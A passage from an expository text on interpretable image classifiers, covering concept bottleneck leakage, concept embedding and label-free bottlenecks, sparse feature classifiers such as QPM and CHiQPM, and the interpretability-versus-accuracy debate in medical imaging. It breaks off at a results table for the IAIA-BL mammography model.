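The network classifies both birds correctly, and its explanation for the finch is the red wing. But the thrush also has a red wing, so that can't be how the network tells them apart. If a user looks at the thrush and correctly confirms that its wing is red, the network's prediction changes from right to wrong. If the network had to round its scores to yes or no, it would give both birds the same answer and be right half the time.

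In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training knee networks with a single concept each and comparing each network with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the concept, while the jointly trained network's error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. With all ten concepts, the joint network's error was 0.42. Its single output, which was supposed to represent one feature of the knee, therefore carried nearly as much information about the grade as ten outputs did. The independently and sequentially trained networks had errors much closer to the predictor's, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended.

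They also drew heatmaps for individual concepts and found that "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird. This is weaker evidence, partly because the heatmaps may be wrong, as they admit. The training labels also encourage this behaviour. If every bird of a species is labelled with the same wing pattern, a model can correctly predict the pattern by recognising the species from its head.

Leakage can occur even without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The right answer to both was always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores, and it was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A nine may look slightly more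 like a four than a zero does, and the second network can use small differences like that.

Rounding the scores to yes or no seems the obvious cure. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that it works on artificial data with deliberately useless concepts, where accuracy fell from a high level to about chance. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) builds the same idea into a definition:

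$$I_{\text{Leakage}}=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty about the class $y$, and $c$ stands for the yes/no concepts and $\hat c$ for the unrounded scores. In the invented example, knowing only that the wing is red leaves two equally likely species, which is one bit of uncertainty. The unrounded score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

By this definition, yes/no concepts can't leak, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) takes that view of bottlenecks with rounded scores. Mahinpei and colleagues are more doubtful, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can capture a lot about simple images. Both can be right, because the formula measures what rounding loses but doesn't test whether a "yes" to "red wing" means the wing is red.

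Because of leakage, a small accuracy gap is weak evidence that a bottleneck network is interpretable. The network may come close to a black box's accuracy either because the named attributes are enough to identify the birds, or because the scores carry whatever information a black box would have used, under names that people chose. On CUB-200, joint training is 4.4 points more accurate than sequential training, and some of that gain may well come from leakage.

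### Vectors in place of scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, claimed in their subtitle to go "Beyond the Accuracy-Explainability Trade-Off". They noted that a single number per concept leaves little room for information, and gave each concept two vectors instead. One, $\hat c_i^+$, represents the concept when it is present, and the other, $\hat c_i^-$, when it is absent. The network predicts a probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present and passes on a mixture:

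$$\hat c_i=\hat p_i\,\hat c_i^{+}+(1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^{-}$$

If the network gives a white wing a probability of 0.1 but a person can see one in the image, they can set $\hat p_i$ to 1, and the network then uses only the "present" vector. During training, the researchers make such corrections at random a quarter of the time so the network learns to respond to them.

Concept embedding models matched or beat a black box of the same capacity in these experiments. On a dataset of celebrity faces with 256 classes and six concepts, they were about 5 points more accurate. But six yes/no answers have only 64 possible combinations, so a network using only those answers could predict at most 64 of the 256 classes. Any accuracy beyond that limit must come from other information in the concept vectors.

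Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present this extra content as an advantage. On CUB-200, their vectors for "has white wings" form two clusters, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. Within each cluster, birds of the same type lie close together. They take this as a sign that the vectors capture more meaning than the label. It also looks like the earlier example of the finch and the thrush, since the classifier can identify the species from a vector named after the wing.

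Their measure of interpretability would not detect this extra information, because it groups similar vectors and checks only whether the images in a group share a concept label. On CUB-200, where the species determines every concept label, a vector that encoded the species and nothing about the wing could score well.

The corrections worked in concept embedding models, and much better than in networks that add unnamed outputs beside the concepts. When the researchers deliberately set a few concepts to wrong values, the concept embedding models lost little accuracy. The researchers suggest that the vector for a wrong value still carries useful information about the class. This protects a user who makes a mistake, but it also means that the prediction depends on more than the concept values the user can see.

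*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that concept embedding models may be less interpretable than plain bottlenecks because they amplify leakage. In a small test in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), each predicted concept carried more excess information about the class in a concept embedding model (0.098) than in a plain bottleneck (0.052), though these figures come from one training run. Another design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so low leakage doesn't prove that a model is interpretable. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding penalties during training consistently reduced leakage on CUB-200 and two other datasets.

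### A path around the concepts

Labelling 112 attributes is slow, and most datasets have no such labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) took the concepts from other sources. For each concept, they collected 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and found the direction in the backbone's features that best separated the two groups. A new image's concept score measures how far its features point in that direction, and a sparse linear classifier (one with few non-zero weights) turns the scores into a class. The method is "post-hoc" because it converts a network that has already been trained. The new classifier makes its own predictions rather than explaining those of the old one.

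Where there were too few concepts, they added a residual path, which is a second linear classifier that takes the backbone's features directly and adds its output to the class scores.

| Dataset and source of concepts | Black box | Concepts only | Concepts and residual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200, labelled images | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10, labelled images | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
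| CIFAR-100, labelled images | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, words through CLIP | 70.1% | 60.0% | 69.1% |

The abstract says that any network can become a bottleneck of this kind "without sacrificing model performance". That is nearly true with the residual path, but with the concepts alone, accuracy drops 18 points on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. For at least 16 of every 100 images in that dataset, the network gets the right answer only because of the residual path, which the concepts don't explain.

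The close match on CIFAR is expected. The black box is a linear classifier on CLIP's features, and the concept scores are also linear in those features. Adding the residual path gives another linear classifier on the same features, which could in principle reproduce the black box exactly. The network then no longer has to predict through named concepts, so we can't use its accuracy to judge whether that requirement hurts performance.

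Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual path mostly changed the prediction when the concepts alone gave a wrong one, but they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. A user can delete the path to see what the concepts predict without it, which is an advantage over networks where the extra information is hidden inside a concept score. Overwriting a concept doesn't change the residual path, and *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that adding one slightly improved accuracy but had no significant effect on how much corrections helped.

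### Concepts from a language model

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used no concept labels and were the first to build a concept bottleneck for ImageNet. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted concepts that were too long, too similar to a class name or to each other, or apparently absent from the training images.

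The researchers used CLIP instead of human annotators to score how well each concept matched each training image. For each concept, they trained a weighted sum of the backbone's features to be high on images that CLIP scored highly, and dropped the concept if the sum didn't match CLIP's scores well enough. Finally, they trained a sparse linear layer with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Their ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, and their CUB-200 model has 211.

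The ImageNet model scores 72.0%, against 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On CUB-200, with a ResNet-18 backbone, the concept model scores 74.3% and the ordinary model 76.7%. A sparse last layer on ResNet-50's unnamed features scores 74.4% on ImageNet, so sparsity accounts for 1.7 points of the ImageNet loss and named concepts for the other 2.4. Oikarinen and colleagues say that the concepts do not reduce accuracy compared with such a sparse model, which is true on some of their datasets but not on ImageNet or CUB-200.

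Oikarinen and colleagues also report a lead of almost 15 points over the post-hoc bottleneck on CUB-200, but this is misleading because the two teams started from different baselines. Both say they took a ResNet-18 for birds from the same public collection, yet Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured 61.2% for the original network and Oikarinen and colleagues measured 76.7%. Each bottleneck is 2.4 points below its original network, so the two methods lose about the same amount of accuracy. Differences in backbone also make results on ImageNet hard to compare. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) reports 84.0% with concepts from GPT-3, but it builds on CLIP's features, and that figure alone doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using concepts.

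Some of the concepts the language model generates can't be seen in an image. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) point out in *VLG-CBM* that the label-free models include concepts such as "loud music". An output with that name must respond to something visible, perhaps a stage or a crowd, but the user can't tell what.

### Random concepts

If a network can use "loud music" to classify photographs, the names may not matter much to its accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues proved that with enough concepts they needn't matter at all. Suppose a backbone has only two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and we make two "concepts" by mixing them arbitrarily:

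$$g_1=2z_1+z_2,\qquad g_2=z_1-z_2$$

We can recover the original features from the mixtures $g_1$ and $g_2$, since $z_1=(g_1+g_2)/3$ and $z_2=(g_1-2g_2)/3$. A linear classifier on the mixtures can therefore make the same predictions as any linear classifier on the original features. We could name the mixtures "red wing" and "hooked bill" without changing any predictions.

The theorem covers $k$ random mixtures of $d$ features. If a linear classifier on the original features has weights $w$, the average squared error in reproducing its output from the mixtures is at most

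$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2$$

for $k<d$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. It is zero once there are at least as many mixtures as features. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the 4,505 concepts of the label-free ImageNet model are more than enough. In practice, fewer may do. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which random words matched carefully chosen concepts once there were about half as many as features.

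The proof applies when every class can use every concept. A class in the label-free model uses only 25 to 35, which makes it harder to reassemble the features. Srivastava and colleagues turned this into a rule for fair comparison, the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC}=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\{w_{ij}\neq0\}$$

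Here $C$ is the number of classes and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from concept $j$ to class $i$. The paper recommends comparing networks at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily inspect five concepts.

### Accuracy with five concepts per class

VLG-CBM takes its concepts from a language model and checks them against the training images. An object detector that accepts text descriptions tries to draw a box around each concept in each image. VLG-CBM drops any concept that the detector never finds with enough confidence, which should remove concepts that can't be seen, such as "loud music". It then uses the boxes as labels to train its concept scores.

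The table shows top-1 accuracy with five concepts per class. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the black-box figures on the same types of backbone.

| | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CUB-200, ResNet-18 | CUB-200, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 41.5% | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 60.3% | 53.5% | 31.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 73.2% | 75.8% | 60.4% |
| Black box | 76.1% | 76.7% | – |

With five concepts per class, VLG-CBM is 3 points less accurate than the black-box model on ImageNet and about 1 point less accurate on CUB-200. The label-free bottleneck loses 4 points on ImageNet with about 30 concepts per class and 16 points with five.

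On ImageNet, VLG-CBM beats the random concepts by 32 points, so its trained concepts clearly contribute something that arbitrary mixtures don't. On CUB-200 with ResNet-18, random concepts reach 68.9%, only 7 points less than VLG-CBM and 15 points more than the label-free bottleneck. That ResNet-18 had already learned to separate the 200 species, which probably explains why almost any mixture of its features is informative. With CLIP's more general features, random concepts reach only 25.4% on the same birds. A budget of five therefore limits leakage much less when the backbone has trained on the same classes. For this reason, the 1-point gap on CUB-200 is not good evidence that birds can be identified from five named attributes.

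Limiting a network to a few concepts per class makes its explanation complete. Many papers show a user the five most important concepts of a network that uses far more. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class on CUB-200. This changed 49% of the label-free bottleneck's predictions and 81% of those from the *Language in a Bottle* model, so the five concepts shown often did not determine the answer. It changed 0.12% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which was trained with that limit.

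Researchers still compare models at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), but they disagree about whether it is the right measure. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* objects that it limits a network to a small vocabulary of concepts when there are few classes. With two classes and an NEC of 5, a network can use at most ten concepts, even if different photographs call for different ones. The paper proposes counting how many concepts make up most of the contribution to each decision, which allows a large vocabulary as long as each explanation is short.

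*Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead arranges the concepts in a tree, where each branching point uses its own small set. A tree with a hundred branching points would then need roughly a hundred times as many random concepts as a single layer, because each branching point would need enough of its own. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by planting information from useful concepts in irrelevant ones and counting how often a model selects the irrelevant ones at a given NEC.

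Because the counting rule is disputed, the 73.2% on ImageNet is best treated as a 2024 result for one backbone under one rule. A network could meet any of these budgets and still have a "red wing" score that measures something else, because each concept score is an unrounded number computed by a deep network. A concept budget limits how much a person has to read, but someone still has to check that each score measures the concept it is named after.

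## Sparse classifiers on pretrained features

A concept bottleneck is trained to score concepts that developers have named in advance. Developers can instead keep the features that a strong backbone has already learned, let each class depend on only a few of them, and then find out what those few respond to. This may lose less accuracy because the features don't have to match named concepts, but some of them may turn out to have no clear meaning.

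### Fitting a sparse last layer

The last layer of ResNet-50 is a weighted sum that a person could check if it were shorter. For ImageNet it has about 2 million weights, because each of the 1,000 classes uses all 2,048 features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the backbone alone and refitted only this layer, with a penalty called the elastic net:

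$$\min_{W}\; L(W)+\lambda\Big[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{c,k}w_{c,k}^2+\alpha\sum_{c,k}\lvert w_{c,k}\rvert\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the elastic net, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between its two parts. The absolute values push many weights to exactly zero. The solver starts with $\lambda$ so high that every weight is zero and lowers it in steps, which produces a series of classifiers with more and more features per class. All use the same backbone and training images, so comparing them directly measures how much accuracy is lost to sparsity.

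On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.0% with all 2,048 features to 72.2% with about 20 per class. On a dataset of ten scene types, it fell from 83.3% to 77.4%. Wong and colleagues accepted part of both losses by picking the sparsest classifier whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

A developer who keeps the original layer and reads only its largest weights gets a poor description of it. When the researchers kept only the ten largest weights per class, accuracy dropped from 74.0% to 58.5% with the original layer, but only from 72.2% to 69.8% with the sparse layer.

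Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the network's behaviour. They showed crowd workers five of the features the network used for a class, along with their weights. Each feature appeared as a synthetic picture that strongly activates it. Without being told the class, the workers had to choose which of three photographs the network would rate as most typical of it. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original layer, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Five features are about a quarter of those the sparse layer uses for a class but a tiny fraction of those the original uses, which probably explains much of the difference.

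The features also helped to find faults. Workers noticed that one feature counting towards "ballplayer" responded to chain-link fences, and one counting towards "snorkel" responded to water. When the researchers edited these patterns into other photographs, the sparse classifier's prediction changed to match, and in some cases the original classifier's did too. For over 30% of the sparse classifier's mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. In 71% of the mistakes they examined, workers agreed that the pattern behind the wrong answer was present in the image, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

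However, readable features may themselves reduce accuracy. Wong and colleagues say that synthetic pictures of a standard network's features are often hard to interpret, so most of the pictures they present come from a network trained to resist tiny malicious changes to its input. That network scored 61.2% on ImageNet before sparsification, 13 points below the standard one.

### Accuracy with five features per class

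Twenty features are still a lot to read. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) aimed for an average of five per class, citing psychological research that suggests people can consider about seven things at once. They also retrained the backbone after fixing the sparse layer, so that the features could adapt to it. The table shows top-1 accuracy with ResNet-50.

| Features per class | CUB-200 | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
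|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 86.6% | 93.6% | 76.1% |
| 5 chosen from 2,048, backbone fixed | 84.0% | 92.1% | 62.2% |
| 5 chosen from 2,048, backbone retrained | 86.5% | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| 5 chosen from a shared 50, backbone fixed | 81.7% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| 5 chosen from a shared 50, backbone retrained | 84.0% | 92.0% | 72.8% |

With a fixed backbone, ImageNet accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply as features are removed. Wong and colleagues lost about 2 points going from 2,048 features to 20, but going down to five lowers accuracy by 14 points. With retraining, accuracy stays almost flat down to five features and falls noticeably only below that.

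The flat curve is less impressive than it looks. A network can always get down to one "feature" per class without losing accuracy by treating each class score as a feature. The last step is then trivial to read but explains nothing. Something similar can happen with five features chosen from 2,048, because a feature that serves only one class can become a detector for that class. The explanation for classifying a bird as a cowbird would then be only that the cowbird feature is active.

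This is why Norrenbrock and colleagues also limited the total number of features to 50. With 200 bird species and five features each, the average feature is used for 20 species, so it can't simply detect one of them. Sharing also causes most of the loss in accuracy. On CUB-200, accuracy falls by 0.1 points with five unshared features per class and by 2.6 points with five shared ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the shared version is 3.9 points less accurate than the unshared one. The difficulty is in finding 50 features that are useful for so many classes at once. There are enough combinations to tell the classes apart, since five features can be chosen from 50 in more than 2 million ways.

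The method works better on some backbones than on others. With DenseNet-121 on a larger bird dataset, retraining with all features available lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 64.6%, while the version with 50 shared features reached 80.5%.

Five features are also more informative if they respond to different parts of the image. *Take 5* therefore adds a term to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{div}}=-\sum_{i,j}\max_k\,\hat s^{\,k}_{ij}$$

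Here $\hat s^{\,k}$ is the $k$-th feature map, rescaled so that its values sum to a total that reflects how active the feature is and how much the predicted class uses it. If two equally important maps both peak on the beak, only one counts at that position. If one peaks on the wing instead, both count and the penalty falls. This term raised the accuracy of the 50-feature model on CUB-200 from 83.4% to 84.0%.

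### Choosing features by optimisation

*Take 5* picked its 50 features one at a time and gave each a weight for each class. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, chose all the features and assigned them to classes in one calculation, and dropped the weights. A class score is now the plain sum of five features. Let $s_d$ be 1 if feature $d$ is among the 50 and 0 otherwise, and let $w_{c,d}$ be 1 if class $c$ uses it. The calculation maximises

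$$\sum_{c,d}a_{c,d}\,w_{c,d}\,s_d\;-\;\sum_{d,d'}r_{d,d'}\,s_d\,s_{d'}\;+\;\sum_d b_d\,s_d$$

The first sum rewards giving a class the features that correlate with it. Here $a_{c,d}$ is the correlation between the feature and the class label over the training images. The second sum penalises choosing two features that correlate with the same classes, and the third favours features whose activity is concentrated in one place. The solution must use exactly 50 features and give each class exactly five, and no two classes can have the same five.

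Here is a smaller invented case, in which we choose three of four features and give each species two:

| Feature responds to | Correlation with cardinal | Correlation with scarlet tanager |
|---|---|---|
| Red body | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Red breast | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Crest | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Black wing | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both species would do best with the two red features, red body and red breast, but they can't have the same pair. Going by correlation alone, the best choice is red body and red breast for the cardinal and red body and black wing for the tanager, which totals 2.05. If choosing both red features carries a 0.3 penalty because they are nearly duplicates, that total drops to 1.75. A better solution then gives the cardinal red body and crest and leaves the tanager's features unchanged, for a total of 1.90. The two species now share one feature and differ in one, so the explanation shows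 directly how the model tells them apart.

A commercial solver usually finds the assignment in under four hours for birds or cars and in about 11 hours for ImageNet. It solves a slightly relaxed version of the problem, and Norrenbrock and colleagues estimate that the solution is within 1% of the true optimum. They then fix the assignment and retrain the backbone.

The next table compares the results with the black-box ResNet-50, using numbers from the QPM paper and its successor, CHiQPM. The bird images are cropped to the annotators' bounding boxes.

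| Model | CUB-200 | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Five features per class, backbone fixed | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| *Take 5* model | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

QPM is 1.5 points less accurate than the black box on birds, 0.3 on cars and 1.9 on ImageNet. Removing the duplicate penalty and the preference for localised features lowered its accuracy on birds from 85.1% to 84.6%, so making the features more distinct seems to have helped slightly here too.

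The ImageNet comparison favours the sparse models because they get more training. The black box is a standard pretrained network, while QPM starts from that network and trains for another 40 epochs, and CHiQPM for another 70. A sparse version might not stay within a point or two of the longer-trained ResNet-50 from the B-cos comparison, which scored 80.9%.

Norrenbrock and colleagues also propose measures of interpretability. One checks whether a class's five features are active in different places, and QPM scores 90.1% on CUB-200, compared with 57.7% for the black box. Contrastiveness checks whether each feature is clearly on or off, and QPM scores 96.0%, compared with 74.4% for the black box. Structural grounding takes the 25 pairs of species that annotators described most similarly and checks whether the model also represents them similarly. QPM scores 47.9% and the black box 34.0%.

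These measures capture reasonable things to want from a feature, but none of them tests whether a person understands it. On another measure, which checks that features don't belong to a single class, the black box scores slightly higher than QPM, at 98.0% against 97.0%. A feature that responds a little to everything would also score well on this measure.

The examples are more persuasive. QPM distinguishes shiny from bronzed cowbirds by one feature, which responds to the bronzed cowbird's red eye. It distinguishes Rottweilers from Dobermans by the head, and it misclassified a Doberman as a Rottweiler in a photograph where the head wasn't visible. Someone who had read the explanation could have predicted that mistake.

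### Similar classes and sets of predictions

Such neat comparisons are rare in QPM. On CUB-200, a species shares four of its five features with only 0.13% of the other species on average. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint that makes similar classes share all but one feature, set so that each class has about one such match. Forcing more pairs than this starts to reduce accuracy, probably because some of the classes don't have that much in common.

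Near-twins create a problem in training because the network can separate them by changing only the one feature they don't share. In one worked example, that feature receives a training signal about 4,000 times as strong as the others. It may then learn to respond to anything typical of the species instead of the red eye alone. To counter this, CHiQPM adds a term that raises all five features of the correct class together and lowers the rest. It also sets negative feature values to zero, so absent features add nothing to a score. On birds, the new term reduced the share of features active in an image from 39.9% to 22.3% without changing accuracy. Structural grounding rose to 75.0%, which is unsurprising because the new constraint makes the model represent similar classes similarly.

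CHiQPM can also return a set of classes when the evidence is unclear. For a given image, it ranks the features of each class by activity, then groups the predicted class with those that share its most active features. In one photograph of a bronzed cowbird, the eye is too pale to activate the red-eye feature. Two other features clearly indicate a black bird, so the model returns several black species, including the right one.

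Moving up this hierarchy makes predictions less specific but more often correct. With all five features, CHiQPM names one species and is right 85.3% of the time. With the top three, it gives a set of species that averages 2.1 members and contains the right one 91.6% of the time. With only the strongest feature, the set averages about 20 members and contains the right species 96.5% of the time.

CHiQPM decides how far up to go using conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning scores into sets with a chosen error rate. The researchers set aside ten images per class and measured the model's score for each image's true class. If a user wants sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time, the method finds the score that 90% of those images reach and includes every class with at least that score. The guarantee holds on average and only if new images resemble the ones set aside,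 so a hospital that buys a different scanner would have to recalibrate.

CHiQPM's readable sets are larger than those from a standard conformal method that uses the same network but ignores the hierarchy. On birds, they average 1.73 species against 1.32 at 90% reliability, and 9.05 against 2.41 at 95%. The paper calls its sets competitive in size, which is fair at 90%, but at 95% a user must look through almost four times as many candidates in exchange for knowing why they are grouped together.

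### Keeping a large backbone fixed

Retraining the backbone takes time and changes the features, which is unattractive for large general-purpose models. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) instead keeps the backbone fixed. It uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large collection of unlabeled images, and adds a small trainable network on top. This network converts each patch vector into new features, averages them over the image and passes them to a QPM layer. Training it replaces the retraining of the backbone in QPM.

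On full photographs from CUB-200, DINO-QPM scores 88.3% with five features per class, compared with 87.9% for a linear classifier on DINOv2's classification token. On cars, the scores are 94.0% and 91.7%. Cutting to 40 features in total and four per class doesn't change DINO-QPM's accuracy on either dataset.

This isn't evidence that sparsity improves accuracy. DINO-QPM has a non-linear network that the linear classifier lacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their linear classifier scores below the results in the original DINOv2 paper, which used a different evaluation scheme. Their non-sparse model on patch vectors does much worse on birds, at 78.1%, but it is a weak baseline. Much of the 10-point difference may come from a penalty on scattered activity in the feature maps, which substantially raised accuracy during the final training stage.

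Accuracy depends heavily on the backbone. On birds, it is 83.4% with the small DINOv2, 88.3% with the base size, 86.5% with the large one and 37.1% with the original DINO. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the method needs patch vectors that carry information about the whole image, and they found much less of this information in the large DINOv2 and the original DINO. If they are right, the method depends on the same mixing that makes the locations of prototypes unreliable. They report that 95.0% of DINO-QPM's activity falls on or just around the bird, but as with Grad-CAM, this doesn't show which pixels produced the activity.

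Sparse autoencoders are another way to get readable features from a fixed backbone such as CLIP or DINO. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each feature vector $x$ as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary, using only a few patterns at a time. If $h_i$ is the strength of pattern $v_i$, the rebuilt vector is $\hat x=\sum_i h_i v_i$ (leaving out a constant), and a linear class score splits into

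$$w_c^Tx=\sum_i h_i\,(w_c^Tv_i)+w_c^T(x-\hat x)$$

The first part is a sum over patterns that people can try to name. The second is whatever the autoencoder did not reconstruct. Dropping the second part can change predictions. Suppose a finch scores 5.0 and a thrush 4.8, and the second part supplied 0.5 of the finch's score and none of the thrush's. Without it, the finch scores 4.5 and the prediction switches to the thrush. The accuracy lost in reconstruction is the accuracy on $x$ minus the accuracy on $\hat x$. Keeping the second part avoids this loss but leaves some of the score unexplained, as with the residual path in post-hoc concept bottlenecks. Also, each image activates only a few patterns, but a class's score can draw on many more across images, so a full description of one class could still involve thousands of patterns unless the classifier is sparse too.

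### Whether a readable last step is enough

The main objection to all these models is the one Grote and Buchholz raised about prototype networks. A person can easily follow the sum of five numbers, but a deep network still produces those numbers.

Retraining makes this objection stronger. On ImageNet, a layer with 50 shared features scored 44.8% on the original backbone and 72.8% on the retrained one. The last layer was equally simple in both cases, so the backbone must have taken over some of the computation that the 2 million weights used to do. People could at least inspect those weights, but they can't inspect the computation inside the backbone.

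Norrenbrock and colleagues concede in the CHiQPM paper that a feature may respond to more than one thing, and they know of no proper way to measure how often this happens. They say this risk is greater on ImageNet, where each feature is used for about 100 classes. Some ImageNet features also don't seem to highlight the region they respond to, and one consistently placed much of its activity on the same patch. Other features may respond to something real that people have never named.

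A defender can reply that users often need to know only that a feature is active when the eye is red and inactive otherwise, not how the backbone detects the colour. They can test this with photographs, and a small team could realistically check 50 features, but not 2,048. The team would also learn more than it would from a heatmap. If it knew what all 50 features responded to, it could work out the rest of the model's behaviour by adding up their contributions.

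This reply works well for finding faults, as the fence and the snorkel show, but it is weaker as a guarantee because a test covers only the photographs in it. A red-eye feature that also responds to red berries would pass unless the test included a photograph of a dark-eyed bird in a berry bush. It is also unclear how well people could name the 50 features. Wong and colleagues' experiments used layers with about 20 features per class, and the CHiQPM paper leaves studies with people to future work.

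## Interpretable and black-box models in medical imaging

A point or two of accuracy matters much more on a mammogram than on a photograph of a bird. Supporters of black-box models argue that a less accurate model misses more disease, while supporters of interpretable models argue that doctors can't check the reasoning of a black box that influences who gets a biopsy.

### Whether doctors need an explanation

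Some ethicists put accuracy first, because medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, which a series of clinical trials later showed to be false. On this view, hospitals should choose a model by how well it has done in careful tests on the task at hand, even if the one that finds the most tumours is opaque.

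A weakness of the comparison with drugs is that X-ray images, unlike aspirin tablets, differ between hospitals. Defenders of the accuracy-first view accept this, and ask that models be tested on data from varied settings and checked regularly once in use.

The two sides also draw different lessons from a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. Supporters of interpretable models see this as a reason to examine how a model makes its predictions, since a hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would put these patients in danger. Those who put accuracy first reply that the prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it for an untested decision. They seem right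 about the prediction, but people had to notice the pattern before they could see the danger.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also favour testing, but they start from the failures of explanation methods, which can mislead a doctor deciding about one patient. They recommend rigorous validation on internal and external data, and caution against requiring explainability for models used in clinics. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* describes a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who call what people get from post-hoc explanations "ersatz understanding". They do allow that some accuracy may be worth giving up where a fair procedure matters, provided that the model is interpretable from the outset.

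Rudin shares this distrust of post-hoc explanations but concludes that hospitals should replace black-box models. Her research group has built two models for mammograms that provide some evidence on whether hospitals can do so without missing more disease.

### A prototype network for breast masses

Radiologists judge a breast mass partly by its margin, which may be clearly defined (circumscribed), fuzzy (indistinct) or surrounded by spikes (spiculated). For *IAIA-BL* (2021), Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet, which compares image parts with stored examples, to recognise these margin types. It did well on validation images but relied on regions that had nothing to do with the margin, a fault that the validation results alone would not have revealed.

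To correct it, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. IAIA-BL adds a penalty to ProtoPNet's training objective, which in slightly simplified form is

$$\text{Fine}=\sum_i\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{own class}}\lVert m_i\odot A_{ij}\rVert+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other classes}}\lVert A_{ij}\rVert\Big)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the map of similarities between image $i$ and prototype $j$. The mask $m_i$ is 0 at pixels the radiologist marked and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the map and mask pixel by pixel. A prototype of spiculated margins is therefore penalised for responding outside the marked area of a spiculated mass or anywhere on a circumscribed one. For images without such marks, a box around the whole mass serves as the marked area. IAIA-BL also averages the nine best matches among 196 positions, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the best one.

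A second layer then predicts cancer from the three margin scores alone:

$$-16\,s_{\text{circumscribed}}-10\,s_{\text{indistinct}}+6\,s_{\text{spiculated}}$$

A higher total means a higher probability of cancer, and a radiologist can question any of the three weights. This design is in effect a small concept bottleneck. Barnett and colleagues train the last layer separately so that the cancer labels can't distort the margin scores, although unrounded scores may still leak some information.

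The dataset has 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. Excluding two margin types left 516 images, 78 of them for testing. The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Black-box VGG-16 |
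|---|---|---|---|
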